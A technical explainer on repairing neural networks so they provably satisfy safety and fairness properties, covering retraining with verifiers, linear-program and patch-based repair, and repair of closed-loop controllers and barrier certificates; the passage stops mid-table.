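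Most properties in practice have bounded inputs, so this example matters less than the last row of the table. Ordinary verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, which may not be the worst. In the small network, such a verifier might return (0.85, 0), then (0.875, 0), then (0.883, 0), with the first input approaching 0.9. Each correction lowers v1 just enough to fix the latest counterexample, first to 0.94, then to 0.91 and 0.906. Because v1 approaches 0.889 and never reaches 0.8, the network still violates property B at (1, 0) after every round.

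A safety margin prevents this in the small network. If each correction brings y down to 0.79 instead of 0.8, the difference between the inputs of the next counterexample on that side must be more than 1% larger. The difference cannot exceed 1, so each weight needs fewer than 20 corrections. SpecRepair's retraining also requires a small margin, which was 0.0001 in the experiments of Boetius and colleagues. In a full network, though, retraining can make the function steeper from one round to the next, and then the margin does not limit the number of corrections.

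Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop ends with high probability, because a large enough network can satisfy any achievable property of the kind they use and because learning theory bounds the number of examples needed. The argument is incomplete, because that theory guarantees only a small average error, whereas a certified network must never violate the property. They leave a proof for particular kinds of property to future work.

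Endless loops have not been a problem so far. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for aircraft control, digit recognition, collision detection and database lookup, and saw no run with an unusually high number of rounds. Repairs failed either because time ran out or because retraining could not remove the counterexamples already found. The researchers also modified ERAN to return the worst counterexample, which slowed repair of the larger networks. Repair usually needed fewer rounds, but each search took so much longer that only about 82% of the ACAS Xu repairs finished within three hours, compared with all of them when ERAN stopped at the first counterexample.

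### What does it cost to verify again?

The verifier has to check the changed network in every round, as after any repair. The early rounds are often quick because the verifier can stop at the first counterexample. The last round usually takes the longest because the verifier has to cover the whole input set.

A fast attack can replace the verifier in most of the early rounds. On MNIST, Boetius and colleagues used projected gradient descent until it found no more counterexamples, and only then called the verifier. This was the fastest approach in 70% of the repairs, and the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. On ACAS Xu, the same attack generally found no counterexamples. SpecRepair's own optimiser found them about ten times faster than the verifier, but the overall time saving was smaller because some repairs needed more rounds and the final verification sometimes took longer.

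For small networks, verification often takes less than half of the total time. Zavatteri and colleagues spent more time on training than on verification in 29 of their 30 runs. In the HorizontalCAS repairs by Yang and colleagues, the analysis took between 5% and 42% of the total time. Verification takes a larger share on networks that are hard to verify, where a single proof can take hours.

Reusing parts of earlier proofs could reduce the computation that verification needs. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies one way to do this, using templates. A template is a box of values at a hidden layer from which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives a safe output. If the values for a new question fall inside the box, the verifier can stop. In the repaired small network, y = 0.8·(h1 + h2), so a box in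 which h1 and h2 are both at most 0.5 is a template for property B. For inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5), neither neuron exceeds 0.2, so the verifier can complete the proof without analyzing the output layer.

If a share ρ of the questions match a template after layer k of L equally expensive layers, the verifier saves a fraction

ρ·(L − k)/L

of its work, minus the time for building and comparing templates. With seven layers, a template after the second and a match rate of 80%, that is 57% before the deductions.

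Match rates varied widely between networks. A template has to allow for every ReLU that is unstable in any question it covers, so it becomes too loose to prove anything if different questions make different ReLUs unstable. Certified training can help here too, since networks trained that way generally had higher match rates than networks from ordinary training.

Das and colleagues tested 48 combinations of network, verification method and question generator, with 750,000 questions per network about changes to a few pixels. An older policy, which always places one template at each of two fixed layers, made verification up to 1.91 times as fast where templates suited the network and up to 14% slower where they did not. Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample questions, then either chooses the layers or switches templates off. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the older policy, and it slowed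 verification by only about 1.6% where templates were useless.

These gains are modest, and they come from answering many questions about one unchanged network, whereas a repair loop repeats the same question about a network that keeps changing. A template stays valid only if the layers after it stay the same, and a reachable set only if the layers before it do. In the repair by hand, only the output weights changed, so the verifier could have kept its result for the hidden layer and recalculated only the last step. Ordinary retraining adjusts every layer, which invalidates both. Das and colleagues point out that this is why reusing results is harder for networks than for conventional software, where an edit usually affects a small part of the code. They cite earlier methods that adapt templates to a slightly altered copy of a network, such as one with rounded weights. A lightly retrained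 network might be similar enough for these methods to work, but their experiments did not include repaired networks.

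## How can a repair be guaranteed by construction?

Some methods turn the property into constraints on the weights and use a solver to find weights that satisfy them. Any repair the solver finds meets the constraints by construction, whereas a retrained network has to be checked by the verifier before anyone knows whether the repair worked. If the solver finds no repair, it can sometimes prove that none of the requested kind exists, which retraining can't do. The guarantee covers only the inputs in the constraints, and the network may get worse on others.

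### Repair as a linear program

Solving a linear program means finding the numbers that minimise a linear expression while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Repair takes this form when only the output layer changes, because the hidden neurons then have fixed values for a given input. For the small network, y is v1·h1 + v2·h2, which equals v1 at the input (1, 0).

Property B limits y to 0.8 on the whole square. The diagonal x1 = x2 cuts the square into two triangles, and the network is linear on each of them. A linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner, so it is enough to check the corners:

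- Where x1 is at least x2, the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the outputs there are 0, v1 and 0.
- Where x1 is at most x2, the corners are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the outputs there are 0, v2 and 0.

Property B therefore holds everywhere if and only if v1 and v2 are both at most 0.8. With Δ1 and Δ2 for the changes from their original value of 1, the linear program is

minimise |Δ1| + |Δ2| such that 1 + Δ1 ≤ 0.8 and 1 + Δ2 ≤ 0.8.

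An absolute value is not linear, but the solver can replace |Δ1| with a new variable t that must be at least Δ1 and at least −Δ1. The solution lowers each weight by 0.2, a total change of 0.4. The retraining loop took three rounds to reach the same weights.

This is a region repair. A point repair of (1, 0) alone has a single constraint, v1 ≤ 0.8, and a total change of only 0.2. Like the first round of retraining, it leaves the violation at (0, 1). The result is still a correct solution to the problem given to the solver, which did not include that input.

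### Separating the switches from the values

Hidden layers are harder to repair because their weights determine both the values a layer passes on and which ReLUs are active. Suppose the first hidden neuron computes h1 = ReLU(a·x1 − x2), where the weight a starts at 1. At the input (0.5, 0.4), h1 is 0.1. Lowering a to 0.8 brings h1 to 0, and lowering it further has no effect because the ReLU is now off. The output is therefore not a linear function of a, so a solver has to consider both states of the ReLU, and repairing even one hidden layer is NP-hard.

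Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by making two copies of the network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and only determines which ReLUs are active. The value copy computes the output, and each of its neurons is on only when the matching neuron in the activation copy is on. Before any repair, the two copies together give the same outputs as the original network.

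The repair then changes one layer of the value copy. At (0.5, 0.4) the activation copy always reports that the first ReLU is active, so the value copy passes on 0.5a − 0.4 for every a. At a = 0.6 that is −0.1, which an ordinary ReLU could never return, but the formula is now linear in a. The same holds for every layer and every input:

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)·Δ.

Here N(x) is the original output, Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights, and J(x) contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The formula is exact however large Δ is, so each requirement on the output at x becomes a linear inequality in Δ.

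Solving the linear program gives the smallest change to that layer that satisfies all the constraints, measured by either the total size of the individual changes or the size of the largest one. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer of the value copy can satisfy the constraints. The method also works with sigmoids and other curved functions, because the value copy can replace each curve with its tangent at the point that the activation copy computes.

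Region repair also relies on the creases staying fixed. In an ordinary network, changing a would shift the crease between the two triangles. In the two-copy network, the triangles stay where they are and the network remains linear on each, so checking the corners is still enough. This works only for ReLUs and other functions made of straight pieces.

The repaired function may jump at a crease, so a corner there has to be checked once for each neighbouring region. For example, if the value copy lowers a to 0.8, the output near (1, 1) is about −0.2 on one side of the diagonal and 0 on the other.

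The same example shows that the smallest change to the weights need not be the smallest change in behaviour. Lowering both a and the matching weight on x2 in the second neuron to 0.8 also repairs property B, this time in the hidden layer. The weights again change by 0.4 in total, but two equal inputs of 1 now get a "distance" of −0.2, whereas the output-layer repair leaves it at 0.

### Repairing an image classifier

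Sotoudeh and Thakur tested point repair on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, which they limited to nine classes. Before repair, it correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary test photographs, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that image classifiers often get wrong. They asked for correct answers on 100, 200, 400 or all 752 of these photographs and tried to repair each of the 10 layers that have weights. They also measured drawdown, the loss of accuracy in percentage points on about 500 ordinary photographs.

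| Images to correct | Layers with a repair | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 to 10.2 |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 to 13.8 |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 to 15.4 |

With 752 images, the solver proved that two of the layers had no repair and ran out of time on a third. Fine-tuning, or further training on only the difficult images, also corrected all of them in every test. However, it reduced accuracy more than the best provable repair did, and with all 752 images it took 82 to 153 minutes, compared with eight and a half minutes to repair the best layer.

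Although every repair in the table is the smallest possible for its layer, with 752 images, repairing one layer lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points and repairing another lowered it by 59. Repairing later layers generally did less damage, but the linear program does not show in advance which layer is best. To find out, a user has to repair each layer and measure the drawdown, which took just over four hours when Sotoudeh and Thakur ran the layers one after the other.

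The test also doesn't show whether the repaired network handles other difficult photographs better. The 752 images have no common feature, so the researchers had no set of similar images to test it on.

### How large a region can a repair cover?

Region repair needs a list of all the linear regions and their corners. For a network with m neurons and an n-dimensional region, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number of linear regions to grow in proportion to m^n. In practice, they could list the regions along a line for large networks and on a plane for medium-sized ones.

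A line can still describe something useful, such as every amount of fog on an image. The researchers paired clean images of handwritten digits with artificially foggy versions and required the right answer at every point on the line between each pair. For 100 such lines, the linear program had 16,024 corners. Repairing the second of the network's three layers raised its accuracy on 10,000 other foggy digits from 19.5% to 62.4%, with a drawdown of 2.4 points. Repairing the third layer instead raised accuracy to 65.5%, with a drawdown of 5.9 points.

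Fine-tuning did better here with one choice of settings. It took 1.6 seconds, reached 79.5% on foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clean ones. With the other settings it lost 31.4 points, and in a similar test with 50 lines it ended up close to random guessing. Provable repair therefore isn't necessarily more accurate on average. Its advantages are that it comes with a proof for every point on the chosen lines and has no training settings that can go wrong.

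ACAS Xu shows how quickly the number of corners grows. Property 8 covers a five-dimensional region, which has too many dimensions to repair in full, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired 10 randomly chosen planes through it. Those planes had more than 150,000 corners. A repair existed only for the last layer, and it took 21 seconds. It corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples and broke none of 5,466 inputs that had been correct. The repaired network still violates property 8 on the remaining 290 counterexamples.

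The researchers also had to make Property 8 stricter, because it accepts either of two advisories and a linear program can't express an either-or condition. At each corner, they required whichever of the two advisories the original network preferred.

### Repairs that keep an ordinary network

A two-copy network needs more computation than the original. A verifier for ordinary ReLU networks also can't process it without extra work, because each neuron's state depends on a value elsewhere in the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave converting it back into a normal network to future work.

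Minimal modification, an earlier method by Goldberger, Katz and two co-authors, avoids this by changing the weights of the ordinary network. It uses the verifier Marabou to find the smallest change to a layer that corrects a list of points. Since the ReLUs can switch on and off as the weights change, the search can take exponential time. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, it repaired only three points on an ACAS Xu network after running for several days.

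APRNN, short for architecture-preserving repair, is a later tool that Thakur developed with other colleagues. It also changes only the original network's weights and biases, but still runs in polynomial time. Like Provable Repair, it guarantees the repair across a region by checking the region's corners. Checking the corners is enough only if the repaired network is linear across the region, so APRNN adds constraints that keep each ReLU either on or off throughout it.

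This condition can be restrictive. On property B's square, a linear function's values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) must have the same sum as its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The distance between x1 and x2 should be large at the first two points and zero at the other two, so a network that is linear on the whole square can't approximate this distance well. A user would have to divide the square into the two triangles first.

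### Patches that act only in one place

REASSURE, by Fu and Li, repairs a network by adding a small patch network for the linear region that contains a faulty input, instead of changing weights that every input shares. The patch corrects the output in that region and is designed to have almost no effect elsewhere. But linear regions can be tiny, so repairing one may leave the fault in the region next to it.

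*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, a tool that uses larger areas and is designed to make a network locally robust around chosen images. Each image has a box of allowed changes and its own patch. The program checks which box an input is in, then adds the output of that box's patch to the output of the unchanged original network.

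Suppose the small network must classify all allowed inputs within 0.2 of (0.9, 0.1) as "far apart", which requires y above 0.5. The lowest output in that box is 0.4, at (0.7, 0.3), so the property fails. A patch that adds 0.2 inside the box raises the minimum to 0.6. The patch changes nothing outside the box, so the output jumps by 0.2 at the edge.

PatchPro trains its patches instead of solving for them. The loss is an upper bound on the worst violation in the box, which PatchPro computes with DeepPoly's linear bounds. When the loss reaches zero, the bound proves that the property holds throughout the box. If training gets stuck, PatchPro cuts the box in half along the most promising input and continues. It can repair a box with 784 dimensions because it doesn't have to list the box's corners.

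Chi and colleagues compared PatchPro with the other tools on networks that classify handwritten digits. For the following results, they used 100 images that an attack had altered by up to 0.1 per pixel. They then tested other altered versions of the same images, and then ran a new attack on each repaired network.

| Tool | Listed images corrected | Other altered versions correct | Images that withstood the new attack | Drawdown (points) | Time (seconds) |
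|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable Repair | 100% | 47.5% | 0% | 5.6 | 174 |
| APRNN | 100% | 46.3% | 0% | 25.8 | 23 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 3.2% | 0% | 0.0 | 3,337 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 32 |

The first three tools corrected the listed images, as they guarantee. They could not cover the boxes around those images, because the boxes have far too many corners to list. On a smaller network, APRNN failed even on the listed images whenever there were 200 or more.

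PatchPro's design helps explain its perfect scores. Inside a box, the right answer is always the same class, so a patch only has to add enough to that class's score. For an image outside all the boxes, PatchPro adds the patches of every box whose image has the same predicted class. This reinforces the network's original prediction, which explains why no accuracy is lost.

The same rule makes the results on new images too optimistic. Two larger networks for small colour photographs had accuracies of 93.4% and 88.3%, and after the repair the same percentages of test images withstood attack, so no attack succeeded on an image that the network had classified correctly. But in this test PatchPro chose the patches based on the unaltered image and kept them during the attack. A real attacker would submit only the altered image, so PatchPro would have to choose patches based on the original network's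 prediction for that image, which the attack manipulates. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect such images.

PatchPro also provides no proof for the colour photographs. DeepPoly's bounds take too long to compute and are too loose for these networks, so PatchPro runs attacks on each image, records the values that reach one of the last layers, and trains the patch on the smallest box that contains them. Other inputs may produce values outside that box.

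Chi and colleagues repaired property 2 on all 35 ACAS Xu networks they tested, using one patch as large as the original network for each. The repairs took 21 seconds on average, and none changed the advisory on any of 5,000 test inputs. Provable Repair changed the advisory on 89% of these inputs and REASSURE on 85%. REASSURE's result is hard to reconcile with its design, because its patches are supposed to act only locally.

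Provable Repair's result also looks very different from the zero drawdown that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured on property 8. One likely reason is that Chi and colleagues gave the tools 500 counterexamples to correct, whereas the planes in the earlier test also contained inputs that were already safe. The constraints on those inputs preserved the network's behaviour.

### Repairing towards a learned rule

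*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses constraint solving to repair networks that are wrong on many ordinary, poisoned or attacked inputs. It first looks for the weights that are probably responsible, then uses a solver to adjust only those.

In the last layer, the constraints are that the right class must get the highest score. For a hidden layer, NNrepair instead checks whether the layer is working properly using a rule about which neurons are on or off. In the NNrepair paper's example, a hidden layer has two neurons, and for every input that the network correctly assigns to class 0, the first is off and the second is on. A misclassified input turns both on, so the first neuron is suspicious. Changing one of its incoming weights from −1.5 to −1.9 turns it off for that input, and the network then gives the right answer.

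To choose which weights to change, NNrepair multiplies each weight by the value that passes through it and takes the absolute value of the product. It scores the weight by averaging these results over the failing inputs and subtracting the average over the passing inputs. The weights with the highest scores have the most influence on the failures. The solver must correct the outputs for the failing inputs while keeping those for the passing inputs correct.

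NNrepair solves a separate problem for each class to produce an "expert" network, then combines the experts. This keeps each problem small, but the solver's constraints apply only to the individual experts, not to their combination. On image classifiers, Usman and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data and 10.40 points on attacked images. The gain on ordinary data was only 0.20 points.

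The rules come from a tool called *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which records the neurons' states on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Each path through the tree is a rule. All the rules hold on the data that produced them, but they may fail on new data. For one rule about the digit 2, only 94.66% of the held-out images that matched it were correctly classified 2s. A hidden-layer repair that satisfies such a rule therefore makes the right answer likely but doesn't guarantee it.

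Prophecy can also use Marabou to prove a rule. Proving a rule about the digit 5 at a layer with 10 neurons took 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2 at a layer with 32 neurons, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three. If a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the set of inputs that the rule has to cover, if necessary to a single example. The proof always succeeds for a single example, but a rule that covers only one input is of little use for repair.

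### Guaranteeing equal treatment

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that repairs a different kind of property, fairness, in networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether someone is a good credit risk. Under their definition, a network treats a person fairly if changing only protected attributes such as gender, race or age never changes the decision. A looser version also allows a small change in one other attribute, such as one working hour per week.

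ProF starts from a list of people and aims for a proof that covers every allowed variation of each of them. It works in two steps:

1. It computes interval bounds on the last hidden layer for each person's variations, and trains the earlier layers to make these intervals narrower. A second term in the loss preserves accuracy on a few hundred ordinary examples.
2. It solves for the smallest change to the output layer that gives all variations of each person the same decision.

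The first step makes the second easier, but only the second guarantees the repair. That step must express "either all yes or all no", which ProF does by adding one 0-or-1 variable per person to select the decision. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, like those that MIPVerify solves.

Loose bounds would force ProF to change the output layer more than necessary. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the network

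y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x1 + 6x2) − 0.1·ReLU(x1 − 6x2),

where the decision is "yes" if y is at least 0. The protected attribute x1 can be anything from 0 to 8, and x2 can vary between −1 and 1. At (4, 0) the output is 0.2, but at (8, 1) it is −0.6, so the decision changes.

Interval bounds allow both ReLUs to output 14 at once, which is impossible. To keep y at 0 or above even in that case, the repair has to change the two output weights by a total of 0.129. The ReLU outputs actually sum to at most 16, and a repair based on that maximum would need a change of only 0.075. ProF uses linear bounds, which limit the sum to 19.6 and require a change of 0.098. Combining linear bounds with unknown weights would normally involve multiplying two unknowns. ProF avoids this by using multipliers for the constraints, on the same principle as PyRAT and β-CROWN.

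Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank customers. They listed 100 people from each dataset and made repairs for one protected attribute at a time, which gave nine cases. The table shows the average share of unfair decisions and includes results for GRFT, which reduced that share the most of three rival methods.

| | Before repair | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
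| The 100 listed people | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Everyone in the dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Accuracy lost (points) | – | 3.32 | 2.27 |

ProF took 18 seconds on average and GRFT took about one second. ProF guarantees the result in the first row, and the other rows show that the repair also helped people who were not on the list. With two protected attributes, ProF still removed all unfair decisions for the listed people, but the share of unfair decisions in the full datasets was 1.85% and the loss of accuracy rose to 2.90 points.

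A fairness repair can always succeed trivially by setting every weight in the output layer to zero, which gives everyone the same decision but makes the network useless. ProF looks for the smallest change, which usually avoids this solution, but its results on the credit dataset look suspiciously close to it. The network's accuracy was exactly 69.67% both after repair for gender and after repair for age, and no test found an unfair decision. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate.

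Network size affects ProF less than it affects Provable Repair's region repair, because ProF's solver changes only the output layer and the number of yes-or-no variables depends only on how many people are listed. A longer list makes the problem harder, exponentially so in the worst case.

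## How are networks that control a moving system repaired?

When a network steers a car or a spacecraft, each action changes the state that the network sees next, so the network and the system form a closed loop. The property requires every path from an allowed starting state to avoid unsafe states. The methods in the previous sections correct a network's answer to a single input. In a closed loop, it may not be obvious which answer was wrong, because the faulty action can come many steps before the system reaches an unsafe state.

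Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 10 m/s². Its controller chooses an action every half second and holds it until the next choice. When the car is 25 metres away and moving at 20 m/s, the controller lets it coast. Half a second later the car is 15 metres away, and from then on the controller brakes as hard as it can. After half a second of braking, the car is 6.25 metres away and moving at 15 m/s. After another half second, it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

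The last two decisions were right. The car needs 20²/(2·10) = 20 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so at 15 metres it could no longer avoid the crash. The mistake was coasting at 25 metres, where braking would have stopped the car with 5 metres to spare. A repair that changes only the last step before the crash therefore cannot prevent it. The states from which no action can prevent a crash form the losing set, which here contains every state with a distance of less than v²/20, where v is the speed.

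### Following the loop with sets

A closed-loop verifier starts with a set that encloses all the starting states, then bounds the actions that the network can choose from them. It uses the equations of motion to enclose all the states that the system can reach up to and including the moment of the network's next decision. If none of these is unsafe, the verifier repeats the calculation from the set of states enclosed at that moment.

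For example, if the car starts between 24 and 26 metres away at 19 to 21 m/s and brakes fully, half a second later it is between 14.75 and 17.75 metres away and moving at 14 to 16 m/s. Such a proof covers only the steps the verifier has checked, unless a new set of possible states lies entirely inside the previous one. The system can then never leave the previous set, so the proof holds for all time.

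Errors build up, because each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. They do not rank the tools, which could choose what to attempt. The table counts the results they list:

| Tool | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
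| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

It is unclear whether immrax proved or disproved the property about controlling a body's orientation. Sasaki and colleagues list the property as disproved but describe it as proved in their text.

No tool was best on everything. CORA proved in 33 seconds that a small drone reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, took 58 minutes to prove the same thing and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved it only for starting ranges 1% as wide. On one double pendulum controller, though, CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes, while CORA's result was inconclusive.

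Training on whole sets of inputs also makes controllers easier to verify in a closed loop. The benchmarks include two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on sets. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so much of the difficulty comes from the repeated steps. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in the ten seconds the property covers. Only CORA verified this property, after shrinking the starting ranges to 40% of their size. No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. CORA's reachable set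 grew far too large, although simulated flights looked stable.

### How ReachECO finds the decision to change

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which uses a failed closed-loop proof to decide where to intervene. ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and take one fixed action in each.

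The controllers in their tests consist of small lookup tables that each turn six yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Gradient descent can train such a controller much like an ordinary network, but the result is exactly a Boolean circuit. Its inputs are comparisons such as "the distance is above 24 metres", so all states with the same comparison results get the same action. The verifier can therefore look up the action for each cell instead of bounding the network, and it approximates only the motion.

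ReachECO works as follows:

1. It moves the boxes of reachable states forward by one decision and cuts them along the cell boundaries.
2. It marks a box as failing if the controller's action there could pass through an unsafe state or end in a state that ReachECO has already found to be losing.
3. For each failing box, it looks for a different action that is safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back to the preceding box and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on. An action counts only if every box it might lead to also has a safe next action.
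4. Each successful search produces a constraint on which actions certain cells may use. A solver chooses one action per cell to satisfy all the constraints together, preferably close to the original actions. If the constraints conflict, ReachECO goes further back.
5. It changes the controller and resumes the forward check from the earliest step that the change affects.

In the car example, the check fails at 6.25 metres. No action helps there or at 15 metres. At 25 metres, braking allows three safe steps, so ReachECO makes the controller brake in that cell. It can also record the states at 6.25 and 15 metres as losing, which shortens later searches.

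The repair adds a small circuit to the controller. The circuit identifies a cell by combining comparisons that the controller already makes, then adds a stored correction to the output. Everywhere else the correction is zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before. REASSURE's patch networks are similar, but the patch here is exact to the last bit.

### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, provided the enclosures of the system's motion are correct. This means that if it returns a controller, no path from the starting set reaches an unsafe state within the number of steps checked. If the check also found a set that the system cannot leave, no path ever reaches an unsafe state.

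ReachECO also always stops, whereas retraining on counterexamples may not. The proof assumes a finite number of cells, replacement actions and time steps, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists. There are then only finitely many possible controllers, and each repair rules out the one that just failed.

The completeness guarantee is more limited. If some choice of actions for the cells would pass the verifier's check, ReachECO is certain to find a safe controller as long as it searches every possible action. That is usually too slow, and the tests used between 1 and 11 replacement actions. A weaker version of the theorem requires only that the search include the actions of one controller that would pass. If ReachECO finds no safe controller, one may still exist. It may use actions that ReachECO didn't try, or the verifier's boxes may have been too coarse to prove it safe.

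The theorems don't guarantee the smallest repair. Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete even for simple games with finitely many states, so ReachECO stops optimising after 60 seconds and uses the best solution found so far.

### Cruise control, docking and steering

In the first test, adaptive cruise control (ACC), a vehicle must avoid hitting another vehicle driving ahead of it at constant speed. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because crashes carry a large penalty.

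The researchers compared ReachECO with loops that alternate between fine-tuning and a verifier, which was BBReach for circuit controllers and NCubeV for ReLU networks. Another method, STLGym, continues trial-and-error training with a reward for keeping a distance. "Outputs changed" is the share of states in which the repaired controller acts even slightly differently from the original.

| Method | Controller | Given the losing set | Proved safe | Time (seconds) | Outputs changed |
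|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Circuit | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning with BBReach | Circuit | Yes | Yes | 25 | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning with NCubeV | ReLU | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| REASSURE with NCubeV | ReLU | Yes | No | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | Circuit | No | Yes | 19 | 12.6% |
| STLGym | ReLU | No | No | 47 | 41.4% |

ReachECO was the fastest, but only its comparison with BBReach used the same kind of controller for both tools. Its changes averaged 0.036 on a scale from −1 to 1, the same as those from fine-tuning with NCubeV, although fine-tuning spread them over many more states. REASSURE changed the least, partly because its network was safer to begin with. Its result is unproven because NCubeV cannot read the patched network. STLGym's controllers still crashed in some simulations.

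Knowing the losing set saves a lot of searching. In a smaller version of the test, with starting distances below 30 metres, repair took 163 seconds without a record of losing states, 29 seconds when ReachECO learned them during the repair, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

The second test, Docking2D, is based on the docking benchmark that the ARCH-COMP tools failed to solve. ReachECO certified three controllers from a larger starting region and analyzed their behavior until the spacecraft had docked, which took more than 850 decisions instead of the benchmark's 40. The runs took 15 to 65 minutes. But Kresse and colleagues trained these controllers themselves, as circuits, so the benchmark is still unsolved for the competition's own network.

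Of three docking controllers, one needed no repair and another needed changes in five cells. The third, which was unsafe in 24% of simulated runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells. Those were less than 0.001% of its cells, but the patch nearly doubled the size of the circuit, from about 6,900 lookup tables to 13,300.

In Car2D, a car has to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed verification. Simulated cars almost never entered some of those cells. The repair may have removed a rare fault that the simulations missed, or a danger that existed only in the verifier's oversized boxes.

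The systems in all three tests have two to four state variables. Searching many steps ahead takes longer as the number of possible actions and resulting boxes grows. Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main open problem.

### Safety certificates

A safety certificate, or barrier certificate, replaces the long chain of sets with a question about a single step. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

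- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is above 0 at every unsafe state.
- From every state that is not unsafe, B(next state) ≤ λ·B(current state), where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The third condition prevents B from rising above 0 once it is at or below 0, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

For the braking car, B = v²/20 − distance works as the certificate. At 25 metres and 20 m/s, B is −5. Full braking leaves B unchanged, because the stopping distance shrinks by as much as the car travels. Coasting for half a second raises B from −5 to 5. The certificate therefore shows the mistake in the step where the controller makes it, one second before the crash.

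Few systems have such a simple formula, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop of training and verification, which works like repair by retraining. The tool FOSSIL automates this loop and can also produce a controller.

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduces the cersyve tools, which also train certificates. They include separate modules for pre-training, adversarial training and training guided by a verifier. To check a certificate, cersyve combines it with the controller and the equations of motion into a single network that an ordinary verifier can process. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, the verifier then has to prove two properties over the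 whole bounded state space. Constraint satisfaction means that every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety rules, and forward invariance means that the system never leaves those states.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A certificate covers only the unsafe states that its developers knew about. If a rockfall blocks part of a mine, a robot's old certificate no longer proves that it is safe there. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, draw a box around the new obstacle and repair the certificate only inside it. By default the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice its width on each side. The repair has up to three stages:

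1. Keep the controller, reuse an earlier certificate network, and solve a linear program for new weights in its last layer.
2. If that fails, adjust the controller inside the box as well, using the remaining violation as the training loss.
3. If that fails too, train a new controller and certificate for the box from scratch.

The linear program can impose its conditions only at finitely many grid points, so it adds a margin to cover the states in between. If B can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, then requiring B ≤ −0.02 at the grid points guarantees B ≤ 0 everywhere. A final check ensures the old and new certificates fit together wherever the system enters or leaves the box.

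Lv and colleagues added five obstacles one after another in each of four benchmarks. Two benchmarks, B1 and B2, are standard control problems. The other two involve driving a car up a hill and swinging a pendulum. The comparison method retrained the controller and certificate from scratch for the whole state space, with a two-hour limit. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles |
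|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 to 15 |
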